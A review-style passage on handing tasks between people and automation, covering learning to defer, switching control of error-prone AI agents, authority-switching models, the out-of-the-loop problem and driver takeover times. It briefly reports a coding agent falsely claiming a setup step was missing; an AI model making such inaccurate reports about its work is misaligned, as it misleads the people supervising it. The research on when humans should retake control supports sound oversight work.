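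How often a task changes hands can affect how well people perform it. In *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation in adaptive function allocation*, Scallen, Hancock and Duley had pilots manage fuel and monitor systems while a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control at fixed intervals of up to 60 seconds. The length of the cycle significantly affected how well the pilots tracked. Because the changes followed a fixed schedule rather than the pilot's condition, the experiment isolates some of the effect of alternation itself.

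Adaptive systems do not necessarily settle down once people get used to them. In a second experiment, Lagu found no strong evidence that the level of automation stabilised within 30 minutes. In a shorter emergency, a team might spend the whole time adjusting.

### Learning to defer

When work arrives as separate cases, such as medical scans or thermal images, a system can choose who should decide each one. In learning to defer, engineers train a model to pass a case to a person when the person's expected error plus a penalty for asking is lower than the model's expected error. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) jointly train a classifier that predicts the answer and a "rejector" that chooses whether the classifier or the person should answer. They train on samples of the person's past decisions, so the system can adapt to that person's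 strengths.

*Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) gives a convenient way to write the cost of asking expert *j*: *αⱼ* if the expert is wrong, plus a fixed charge *βⱼ*. If the model has a probability *m* of being wrong about a case and the expert has a probability *p*, the system should defer when

*αp + β < m*.

Suppose *α* = 1 and interrupting the commander carries a penalty of 0.05. The robot's software has a 30% chance of misjudging a warm shape. If the commander has a 10% chance of misjudging it, the total penalty for asking is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, which is less than 0.30, so the robot should ask. In a picture full of smoke, the software may again have a 30% chance of error but the commander a 28% chance. The penalty for asking is then 0.33, which is more than 0.30, so the robot should answer by itself. A trigger based only on the software's uncertainty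 would give the same result in both cases.

With several experts, the system treats asking each one as another possible answer. A robot that sorts warm shapes into people, machines and embers, and can consult either the commander or a paramedic, has five options for each picture.

Training such a system is harder than writing down the rule. The true loss, which training aims to minimise, jumps whenever a decision changes from right to wrong, so standard training methods can't minimise it directly. Researchers instead use a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag created one by generalising cross-entropy, a common training measure for classifiers, and proved that it is consistent. Roughly, this means that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising the substitute also minimises the true loss.

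That guarantee may not be enough for real models, which have limited flexibility. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that several earlier surrogates also lack realizable consistency. Without this property, training might not find a perfect combination of model and deferral rule even when the chosen type of model includes one. Data are another constraint, because training requires querying the experts. The method in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) limits these queries and chooses them as part of training. This would matter to a commander who did not want to classify thousands of thermal images.

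Deferral helps only if the person is better than the AI on the cases that reach them. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) discusses a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on combining people with AI. When the person was stronger than the AI, the combination outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.66). When the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 (0.37 to 0.71). These studies covered collaboration in general and don't test learned deferral, but they show why a designer shouldn't assume that involving a person makes the answer better.

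The estimates can also become outdated. They may be based on decisions the commander made in quiet exercises, but on the night of the fire the commander may be tired or busy with an ambulance crew. Errors would then be more likely, and asking would be more disruptive. Treating each case separately also ignores how a mistake in one case can affect the next, which is a serious omission when a person or machine works on a single project for hours.

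### When one error makes the next more likely

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI agent whose errors come in clusters. A coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the misleading result may then cause it to get the next diagnosis wrong. The paper distinguishes an *action incident*, such as an invalid command, from a *state incident*, such as a false claim about the project. In one recorded session, an agent tried to read a script at the wrong location, although an earlier search had shown the right one. About three minutes later, it reported that a setup step was missing, even though the file it had inspected contained that step.

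To represent clusters, they use a Hawkes process, a type of self-exciting model that A. G. Hawkes described in 1971. In simplified form, the rate of incidents of type *i* at time *t* is

*λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + Σ φᵢⱼ(t − s)*,

where the sum covers every earlier incident, *s* is the time when it happened and *j* is its type. The baseline *μᵢ* is the rate without any recent errors. Each past incident adds *φᵢⱼ*, which fades as the incident gets older. An action incident can raise the rate of further action incidents, of state incidents, or of both.

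Suppose an agent makes only one type of error, at a baseline rate of 0.2 an hour. Each error adds 0.6 to the rate, and this increase halves every hour. If the agent made one error two hours ago and another just now, the rate is 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.6 = 0.95 an hour, nearly five times the baseline. After two hours without another error, it falls to about 0.39. This complicates the simple switching rule, which uses a constant *a*. A manager who assumed that the agent would keep making 0.95 errors an hour would overestimate the gain from a slow handover, because the rate might fall before the person was ready to take over.

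Yan and colleagues tested whether knowledge of earlier errors improves predictions of later ones. They fitted models with and without error history, gave both the same background information, and scored them on records not used for fitting. Each score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to what happened, measured in nats, and a higher score is better.

| Records and prediction | Gain from error history, in nats | 90% interval |
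|---|---|---|
| AgentLogs: when an error occurs | 10.043 | 3.016 to 17.611 |
| AgentLogs: when it occurs and of which type | 15.252 | 6.088 to 25.210 |
| ODCV-Bench: whether a decision fails, per 1,000 decisions | 4.227 | 1.894 to 7.044 |

AgentLogs contains the work of coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The test used 78 sessions with 52 errors, and the timing gain means that the history model gave each error about 21% more likelihood on average. ODCV-Bench records agents doing tasks in which goals and constraints conflict. The analysis covered 950 runs, in which 270 of 9,017 decisions failed. It counted failures such as a missing argument or an unknown tool, not every kind of bad decision.

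All three intervals exclude zero, but the evidence from AgentLogs is weaker than that would imply. An earlier test on 26 of the same sessions, with only 20 errors, gave a timing gain of 1.870 nats with a 95% interval from −2.138 to 6.466. The researchers adopted the larger test set after exploring the data and models, and the intervals do not account for that exploration or for doubtful labels. Only 23 of the 52 test errors followed another error in the same session. For one of the five software projects, the history model predicted slightly worse than the comparison model.

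Errors might cluster because one leads to another, or because some sessions are harder in ways the background information doesn't capture. Recent errors would be a useful warning in either case, but correcting the first error would prevent the second only if the first had contributed to it. Yan and colleagues cite experiments in which inserting mistaken steps into a language model's context made its later steps less accurate, which supports a causal link. That effect did not appear in the tested versions that reason before answering.

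One study simulated a project with two modes to examine what a supervisor should do. In one, a person directs the work with AI assistance and chooses how much effort to spend checking it. In the other, the AI works alone with a small automatic safeguard. Checking reduces the part of the error rate that comes from past incidents but leaves the baseline unchanged. The score rewards progress and final quality, then subtracts operating costs and penalties for checking, instability and each handover.

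The researchers trained a switching policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts to the resulting rewards. The policy has no access to the true error rate, but it keeps counts of past errors. Each incident adds one to the counts for its type, which then shrink at 20 different speeds, so they reflect both recent and older errors.

It also sets only the rate *ν* at which a switch happens, not the exact moment. If that rate stays constant, the average wait is 1/*ν*, and there is a 37% chance that the switch hasn't happened by then. This might describe how an organisation gradually moves staff onto a project, but it would be a poor emergency stop, and Yan and colleagues note that critical incidents may require an immediate override.

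They ran each policy through 4,096 simulated projects from each starting mode. Scores closer to zero are better, and the ranges are 90% intervals.

| Policy | Starting with the AI | Starting with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with full information | −93.262 (−93.508 to −93.015) | −94.230 (−94.468 to −93.991) |
| Learned switching with error memory | −93.608 (−93.861 to −93.354) | −94.676 (−94.915 to −94.437) |
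| Learned switching without it | −94.954 (−95.198 to −94.710) | −97.219 (−97.407 to −97.031) |
| AI throughout | −98.127 (−98.537 to −97.718) | n/a |
| Person throughout | −96.027 (n/a) | −96.027 (−96.191 to −95.864) |

A project that a person runs throughout can only start with the person, so its single score appears in both columns for reference. Learned switching with error memory beat the all-AI policy by 4.519 when both started with the AI, and the all-human policy by 1.351 when both started with the person. Without the memory, learned switching that started with the person did worse than leaving the person in charge. But adding memory did not improve two other learning methods that the researchers tried. The intervals cover only the variation between simulated projects, not the variation from retraining the policy.

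A better score doesn't always mean a safer project. All-human operation had the highest final quality and the least instability, but it also cost the most. The learned policy fell between the two fixed ones, and its advantage depends on the costs set in the simulation. When the fixed cost of human work rose from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal level, the person's share of the time fell from 76.0% to 13.7% in projects that started with the AI. The average number of incidents rose from 5.05 to 6.20. The person's share increased when errors were more contagious, from 0.9% at half the normal strength to 73.6% at one and a half times.

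With a higher penalty for each switch, the task tended to stay with whichever side started it, as separate thresholds would suggest. Raising the penalty from half to twice its normal level reduced the average number of switches from 1.34 to 0.91 when the AI started, and from 1.92 to 0.66 when the person did. The person's share of the time fell slightly when the AI started and rose from 58.1% to 82.5% when the person did.

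These control results are entirely synthetic. The agent records support using error history for prediction, but no real supervisor used the switching policy, and Yan and colleagues chose how much checking would reduce later errors. They also assume that the supervisor notices each error at once. In the AgentLogs analysis, reviewers could label an error using later evidence that a supervisor would not yet have had. Yan and colleagues expect that delays in detection could let errors accumulate before a takeover, and might make it worth keeping a person on the task for longer.

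## Who should be able to order the change?

A trigger can indicate that a task should be reassigned, but a team also needs to know who may order the change. Suppose the warehouse commander is steering the robot by hand when two fire crews call on the radio at once. Under adaptive allocation, the robot would detect the commander's strain and take back the steering. Under adaptable allocation, it would take back the steering only when the commander pressed a button. Under mixed-initiative allocation, the robot could offer to steer, or the commander could ask it to.

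### What each arrangement costs

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe a trade-off between unpredictability and workload. When the machine orders the change, it can help a person who is too busy to ask, but the person may not expect the change or know what the machine is now doing. A person who orders the change faces fewer surprises but has to notice the need and find time to delegate. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review for the US Army, warn that these extra steps can intrude on pilots who are already overtaxed.

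Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo also expect some operators to resent a computer that determines when they may use their own skills. They report that several simulation studies found no loss of awareness from adaptive systems, but they doubt whether this result would hold in practice.

In mixed-initiative designs, the machine can either ask permission for a change or announce it and go ahead unless the person objects. The two approaches differ most when an overloaded person doesn't answer. If the robot needs consent, the commander keeps steering badly. If it can go ahead unless the commander objects, it takes over the steering from someone who may not have heard the announcement.

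| Arrangement | Gain | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Help can arrive when the person is too busy to ask | The change may surprise the person or come at a bad moment |
| Adaptable | The person knows when the task changes hands | The person has to notice the need and find time to act |
| Mixed-initiative, with consent | The machine can notice the need while the person keeps the decision | An unanswered offer changes nothing |
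| Mixed-initiative, with veto | Help can arrive without an answer | Silence counts as agreement |

A team can use more than one arrangement. In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) designed an assistant called CODA with three modes. It can watch and inform, recommend a change and wait for confirmation, or start a change and notify the controller, who can veto it. CODA may take on only non-critical support tasks, and the controller is always responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Expert controllers helped set these limits in workshops, which show what controllers might accept but not whether the assistant improves their work.

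Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend starting with asking permission or allowing a veto, because both leave authority with the operator. They make an exception for specific safety responses, which a machine could start without permission.

### Experiments that compared the arrangements

There is reasonable evidence that adaptive allocation can help. In one experiment that Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe, participants supervised a simulated drone and a ground vehicle while answering messages. In the adaptive condition, software took over identifying targets if a participant noticed fewer than half of the changes on a map. Participants then noticed more changes than when the software took over regardless of their performance, and they noticed the fewest when they had no such help. *Teaming with Technology*, a meta-analysis, found that adaptive automation reliably reduces workload,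 with moderate gains in performance and safety. But these comparisons don't show whether people would have done better by choosing for themselves when the software took over.

In *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, Ruff and Calhoun (2013) report an experiment in which participants supervised several simulated drones and used automation to help analyse images. In some trials the system changed the level of automation according to their performance, and in others participants could change it themselves at any time. When they had the choice, they did slightly better at a separate change-detection task but took slightly longer to analyse the images. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that delegating kept participants alert but also took up some of their time.

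Highly extraverted participants tended to choose the highest level of automation, at which the system acted unless they vetoed it. Less extraverted participants chose a level that required their consent. An adaptable design can therefore become almost machine-led, depending on who operates it.

Another experiment in the same programme raises doubts about how much the machine's judgement contributes. In one group, the level of automation changed in response to the participant's performance, while in the other it changed after set amounts of time, at a frequency taken from an earlier study. The two groups, 24 people in total, did not differ significantly in performance. A study of that size could miss a modest difference, but some of the benefit may come from variety rather than well-timed help.

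Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, found a stronger case for asking the operator. They had 24 US Army aviators perform four sessions of a computer task that combined four cockpit duties. Software modelled the aviators' workload and either imposed automation or let them choose whether to accept it. The researchers also varied whether the display showed the automation's state and reasons.

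Aviators understood the situation better when changes were voluntary than when they were forced, a large effect (η² = 0.58, the share of variation associated with the type of change). They also trusted the automation more appropriately and spent less effort checking it while it worked (η² = 0.34). Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the more informative display increased workload, reduced comprehension and did not significantly increase trust. The best combination was a voluntary change with the sparser display, and the worst was a forced change with the more informative one.

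Like Ruff and Calhoun's results, these indicate that involving people helps them keep track of what is happening. The added burden differed somewhat between the studies. Choosing the level slowed Ruff and Calhoun's participants, whereas the aviators' workload depended mainly on the display. This may be because answering a proposal takes less effort than watching for the moment to make a change. The aviators' experiment had no condition in which they had to notice every need for a change themselves, so it is better evidence for asking people's consent than for leaving everything to them.

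When the machine orders the change, it also matters whether it takes over a task or hands it back. In *Adaptive automation: automatically (dis)engaging automation during visually distracted driving*, drivers reported the lowest workload when the automation took over steering while they were distracted. In another condition, the automation steered at first and then forced drivers to take back control during the distraction, which gave them more to do when they were already busy. The automated steering never failed in the experiment, so drivers could safely ignore it, but doing so would be risky on a real road.

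### Giving the order in advance

A person can avoid some of the work of delegating by preparing for it. In *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) compare this to a sports team's playbook, which lets a coach call a play by name because the players have already learned it. Likewise, an operator and a machine can share a model that breaks large tasks into smaller ones, so the operator can give instructions at whatever level of detail seems necessary.

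Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, distinguishes five kinds of instruction. In the warehouse, they might be:

- *A goal:* find the missing worker.
- *A plan:* search the ground floor, then the loading bay, then come back.
- *Something to avoid:* stay out of the paint store.
- *Something to include:* send a heat picture from every doorway.
- *A set of priorities:* searching more rooms matters more than saving the battery.

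Miller's prototype applied the idea to planning missions for combat drones. An operator who chose "Airfield Denial" had to specify a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The mission's stages, such as flying in, attacking and flying out, were already built into the software, so it could fill in the rest. The operator could produce a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections, or could also set details such as the formation and altitude for takeoff. If the instructions were impossible, for instance because the target was beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the software had to report that.

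The operator keeps overall authority but lets the machine make its own decisions within limits. If the plan also covers handovers, this is a middle course between adaptive and adaptable allocation. The commander could instruct the robot before the search to take over steering whenever two crews call at once. The commander would then order the change during a quiet period for the robot to carry out during a busy one. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend such allocation before a mission and cite the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a system for Army helicopters, as an example.

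Someone has to foresee the situation, as with the work agreements that van Diggelen and colleagues propose. If the robot finds the ground floor flooded, the commander may have to recognise that the plan no longer fits and write a new one under pressure. A familiar plan could even make the problem harder to notice.

The evidence that people can delegate well under pressure is limited. Ruff and Calhoun report that 19 drone operators found promise in a related design that lets the operator switch between flying by hand and calling a play by voice. They were judging storyboards and a demonstration, and a later evaluation with pilots and gamers found that the interface needed to be more flexible and easier to use. In 2007, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo called the evidence for delegation preliminary and said it remained to be seen whether the benefits would hold up under high workload and stress.

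### A mathematical model of override and agreement

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* and *Flip-Team* (both Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) model authority as well as cost. In both papers, either a person or a machine controls the system at each moment, and the person has higher authority. The person gives up control only if both parties ask for the change. When the machine has control, the person can try to override it, or both can agree that the person should take over.

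Let *D* be the cost advantage of human control: the expected future cost if the machine has control next minus the expected future cost if the person does. A request by the person costs *H*, which includes the effort of refocusing, and a request by the machine costs *A*. An attempted override puts the person in control with probability *p*. When the machine is in control, the team has the following options, with costs measured relative to having the person in control already.

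| Option | Extra cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the machine in control | *D* |
| The person tries to override | *(1 − p)D + H* |
| Both agree that the person takes over | *H + A* |

Overriding is better than leaving the machine in control when *pD* exceeds *H*, or

*D > H/p*.

If *H* = 1, a person whose attempt to override succeeds with probability 0.8 should try when human control is better by more than 1.25. If the probability is 0.2, the threshold rises to 5, because the person incurs the same penalty for a much smaller chance of getting control.

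This threshold matters only if agreement doesn't cost even less. Agreement costs an extra *A* but is certain to work, and it is better than an override when *D* exceeds *A/(1 − p)*. Overriding is therefore the best option for some values of *D* only if *p* is greater than *H/(H + A)*. Suppose *A* is also 1. At *p* = 0.8, the person should override when *D* is between 1.25 and 5, and the two should agree on a takeover when *D* is above 5. At *p* = 0.2, overriding is never the best option. When *D* is 5, it costs 5, while agreement costs 2. Overriding at this *p* would make sense only if *A*, the cost of the machine's request, were at least 4.

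The published rule contains a mistake for people with a low *p*. With *H* = *A* = 1 and *p* = 0.2, it recommends an agreed takeover as soon as *D* exceeds 1.25. But at *D* = 1.5, the takeover costs 2, while leaving the machine in control costs 1.5. *Flip-Team* compares agreement with an override in its proof, but not with doing nothing. The team should wait until *D* exceeds *H + A*, which is 2 here.

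The same costs apply in the other direction when the person is in control. With *H* = *A* = 1, the person and machine should switch to machine control if it is better by at least 2. If the machine requests control and the person doesn't respond, the person keeps the task. This protects human command, but it would be a bad rule for a driver who has fainted. There is a separate argument for letting a machine overrule a person.

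### What *p* means, and what the simulations tested

The two papers use the same equations but define *p* differently. In *Principled Authority Switching*, it is the person's readiness to override, which may fall when the person is tired or trusts the machine too much. In *Flip-Team*, it is the probability that an attempted override succeeds, which may depend on delays in the controls. A low *p* would call for alerting the operator under the first definition and improving the controls under the second. The equations fit the *Flip-Team* definition better, because the team incurs *H* even when the person doesn't get control, which is reasonable if the person tried and failed but odd if they never tried.

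Banik and Hovakimyan propose estimating an operator's readiness by counting how often they override the machine when it has control and hasn't asked for a change. If the estimate is too low, the system could alert the operator. But an attentive operator who watches a robot steer well has no reason to intervene, and would get the same low estimate as one who had fallen asleep. The count would be more informative if it covered only moments when an override was needed.

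*Flip-Team* describes takeover as a cooperative game in which both players try to reduce the same total cost. It adapts earlier models in which opponents fight over control of a system. Banik and Hovakimyan point out that the shared cost makes the game equivalent to a joint planning problem. The model can show when two parties with the same goal should switch control, but it doesn't cover a commander and a robot with different goals.

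Neither paper tested its model with people. In *Principled Authority Switching*, the "human" was a formula that corrected a simulated drone's altitude quickly at a high cost, and the "machine" was one that corrected it slowly at a low cost. Banik and Hovakimyan set *p* at 0.3, then 0.7, then 0.4, and ran 1,000 simulated descents.

| Strategy | Total cost | Average switches | Time under "human" control |
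|---|---|---|---|
| Machine throughout | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human throughout | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Switch when the altitude or speed error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |
| Switching by the model | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |

The model's cost was 6% lower than that of constant human control and 11% lower than that of constant machine control. The paper's conclusion reports reductions of 35% and 47%, which don't match these results. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest that the error-based rule's cost was high because it switched unnecessarily, but it switched about half as often as their own. Each descent lasted only three seconds, which is hardly enough time for a real operator to take control and hand it back.

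*Flip-Team* tested switching on a simulated car that had to stay in its lane, and measured an upper limit on cost across different starting positions. Letting the model switch control lowered this limit by 18.65% compared with constant machine control when the machine started in control, but by only about 1% compared with constant human control. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the human, who was the better controller, and very little came from knowing when to switch.

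### When it is unclear who has control

In these models, exactly one party has control at any moment, and it is always clear which. In a real team, the commander may turn the robot left to avoid a hole while its software turns it right to follow the planned route. Or the robot may hand back the steering while the commander is on the radio and thinks the robot is still steering, so nobody steers it away from the hole.

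Ruff and Calhoun found evidence of such false beliefs, which engineers call mode errors. Participants assigned jobs to drones and then rerouted the drones. They performed better when both tasks had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other mostly manual. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that many small adjustments make it harder to remember what the automation is doing, and that this could cancel the benefit of adjusting it. A designer might therefore move closely related tasks together, even if a finer division would suit the workload slightly better.

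One solution to conflicting commands is to name a single holder of control and make the equipment enforce it. Suppose the robot's motor controller records who has the steering and ignores commands from anyone else. A handover could then work like this:

1. The robot offers the steering to the commander and continues to steer.
2. The commander presses a button to accept.
3. The motor controller records the commander as the holder and stops obeying the robot's steering software.
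4. The commander's panel shows "You are steering".

The explicit acceptance prevents the robot from giving the task to someone who isn't there. Pilots sharing a cockpit do much the same aloud, with one saying "you have control" and the other replying "I have control". In their 2024 review, Vogl and colleagues also recommend clearly signalling when and why control is moving, and giving ample warning before automation disengages.

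The display must stay visible after the change, since the commander may look away and forget. In Veyrié and colleagues' design, the air traffic controller's screen shows who owns each task, the state of the automation, and any action it proposes. The aviators' results are a reason to keep such displays brief, but their fuller display combined the automation's state with its reasons, so the experiment doesn't show that a simple label naming the task's owner would add to workload.

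Acknowledgements can fail too. If the radio loses the offer or the acceptance, the robot keeps steering. But if the radio loses the message that updates the panel, the motor controller will be waiting for a commander who doesn't know they are steering. Another acknowledgement wouldn't solve the problem, because the radio could lose that one as well. The motor controller therefore needs a rule for when commands don't arrive, such as stopping the robot after two seconds without a steering command.

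## Can a person take over in time?

A warehouse commander may not be ready to take over even when a clear signal shows that they are now in control. Automation tends to leave people the rare, difficult interventions, and Bainbridge explained in 1983 why it also makes people less ready to handle them.

She wrote mainly about industrial process plants. When experienced operators change a setting there, they make few adjustments and the plant moves smoothly to its new level. Inexperienced operators overshoot and then overcorrect. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may perform like a beginner when it fails. If a reading then looks strange, the operator can't easily tell whether the original fault or their own clumsy correction caused it. Takeovers also tend to happen when the plant needs unusual treatment, which requires more skill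 than normal from an operator who is out of practice.

Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time depended on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills.

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant has been doing recently. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over at once has no time for this and must act on very little information.

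Telling the operator to watch more carefully doesn't solve this, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. A good controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If one of the warehouse robot's tracks begins to slip and the steering software slows the other to match, the commander sees the robot driving straight until the bad track fails completely. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

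### Out of the loop

A person who watches a machine work gets less feedback than one who does the work, and takes in information more passively. They gradually lose track of the situation. When the machine fails, they have to work out what is happening before they can choose an action, so they act late or act promptly on a mistaken understanding. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

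In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions, and then made it fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. People lost less awareness when they kept more control over the task. Endsley and Kiris thought the loss was most likely caused by a shift from active to passive information processing.

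Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe a wider pattern from their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared designs where the machine did more or less of the work. With more automation, people and machines together performed better while the automation worked, but people did worse when it failed. This pattern is called the "lumberjack effect" because taller trees fall harder.

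The meta-analysis expressed these patterns as rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. The degree of automation had a correlation of 0.51 with routine performance, −0.34 with performance after a breakdown, and −0.29 with situation awareness. Only nine of the experiments measured how well people resumed the task by hand. The method recorded which designs did significantly better but not by how much, so designers can't use it to estimate how many seconds or errors a given level of automation will add.

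Performance after a breakdown suffered most when automation chose actions as well as analysing information. In six experiments that compared these two kinds of design, the move to choosing actions had a correlation of −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. Six experiments are few, but the result fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation. If the warehouse robot only marks warm objects on a floor plan, the commander still has to think about where to send it next. If it also chooses the rooms, the commander can stop thinking about the layout.

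Better automation can make a system safer even if it leaves people less ready to take over, because it also fails less often. Suppose the robot's steering fails ten times a year and the commander mishandles 5% of the takeovers, or one every two years. If improved software fails only once a year but the commander mishandles 20% of the takeovers, that is one every five years. The improvement would make things worse only if the commander mishandled more than half of the takeovers, or if the remaining failures were much more dangerous.

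### Does the same thing happen in real control rooms?

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the lumberjack effect among expert operators in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computer system helped the crews carry out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. The crews worked with a manual version and with three degrees of automation, and had to deal with a valve that failed to close.

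With more automation, the crews handled the failure no worse, and their measured situation awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment didn't test their model. The valve belonged to the plant, and the computer system that helped the crews kept working throughout. A working assistant could well make it easier to deal with a faulty valve. They also object that:

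- the study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after the failure;
- eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference;
- the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values;
- the operators' own ratings did indicate more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.

The objection about the valve matters most for takeovers. A commander whose robot reports a jammed door can still use the robot's map and steering, but if the robot loses its map, the commander loses help they were relying on. The simulator study is reasonable evidence that automation need not hinder people when something else breaks, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the automation itself fails.

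Jamieson and Skraaning have a broader objection that this reply doesn't answer. They think complex plants differ in kind from simple systems and behave in ways nobody can reliably predict, so they doubt that laboratory averages can forecast how well a crew will do. They would rather derive design principles from studies of complex work itself. *Impact of Automation*, by Balfe and colleagues, provides some evidence of that sort. In a complex control task, people's perceived workload fell as automation increased, in both normal operation and disruption, and their performance varied least at the highest level of automation. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unclear how far the lumberjack effect applies to real work.

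### How long drivers take

Researchers have measured takeovers most often in automated driving. On the widely used scale from the engineering body SAE International, a Level 2 car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road. At Level 3, the driver may do something else but must take over when the car signals.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the interval between a request or a critical event and the driver's intervention by steering, braking or pressing a button. Takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds across 520 experimental conditions, with condition averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

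Their comparisons within studies show what lengthens or shortens it.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, compared with less | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic, compared with none | +0.49 s |
| Looking at a screen or text without holding it | +0.29 s |
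| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
| A request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of signal each come from five or fewer studies. The traffic figure also conflicts with *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies and associates higher traffic volumes with shorter takeover times. Traffic may give drivers more to check but also make the situation feel more urgent, so the net effect could depend on the scenario.

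Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they check their mirrors and adjust their posture before taking the wheel. The longest average takeover time, 19.79 seconds, came from a condition with a 60-second countdown, so it was a leisurely response and not a failure. Takeover time reflects how soon drivers want to act as well as how fast they can, which may also be why the meta-analysis found no consistent effect of age.

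Average takeover times are a poor basis for safety margins. If nine drivers take over in two seconds and a tenth driver takes nine seconds, the average is 2.7 seconds, but a car that allows seven seconds still gives the tenth driver too little time. Real takeover times have a similar long tail of slow responses. The published averages also leave out participants who never reacted, which makes drivers look faster than they are. Zhang and colleagues warn that their analysis cannot establish how much time is safe, because crashes may come from extreme cases such as a sleeping driver.

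Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) cite data from four car manufacturers on 1,143 takeovers and calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the simulator-based literature. Ordinary drivers may not be faster on real roads than in simulators, however. If many of the manufacturers' drivers were testing the cars, they would already have been watching for trouble.

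### A fast reaction is not yet good control

Many studies measure takeover time up to the moment the driver turns the steering wheel by two degrees or presses the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. A startled driver can do either before checking the next lane. Zhang and colleagues point to experiments in which drivers under time pressure or mental load responded fast but braked or steered dangerously hard, so a short takeover time can be a sign of danger.

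Researchers need other measures to judge the quality of a takeover. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) records the shortest time to collision, the largest steering angle, and the strongest acceleration and braking between the takeover request and the lane change. Drivers' lifetime driving distance and age were the best predictors of time to collision, better than their ratings of their own takeover skill. No single measure is enough. Liang and colleagues note that a driver can achieve a comfortable time to collision by braking abruptly, in which case the takeover is not smooth.

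Drivers need time after their first reaction to look around, decide and manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues call the total time before the car reaches its limit the time budget, and divide it as follows:

*time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer*.

In the studies compared, the recommended time budgets left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds after an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. In a cited experiment that tested buffers of three to six seconds, four seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below a chosen rate.

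Many experiments have used a budget of seven seconds. A four-second buffer leaves three seconds for the first reaction, slightly more than the 2.72-second average. A driver who needs five seconds to react would have two left to deal with the hazard. Liang and colleagues report that drivers given seven seconds had low situation awareness, and that this may be too little time for most drivers in real takeovers.

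One proposal is that a car should predict how long its driver will need to take over and then add a buffer. Sensors in the steering wheel and pedals can detect whether the driver is physically ready, and a camera can track where they are looking. But if the request to take over comes too early, the driver may see no problem and treat it as a false alarm. The car must also predict far enough ahead that it will reach a limit, which is possible for the end of a motorway but not for a sensor that fails without warning.

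### What the UN requires of automated lane keeping

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane and speed on motorways and similar roads while the driver does something else. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, and amendments adopted in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h. When the system needs the driver, the procedure is roughly this:

1. The car signals a "transition demand" and continues to drive.
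2. If the driver doesn't respond, the car intensifies the warning within four seconds.
3. If there is still no response, the car may begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre" once at least ten seconds have passed since the demand.
4. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

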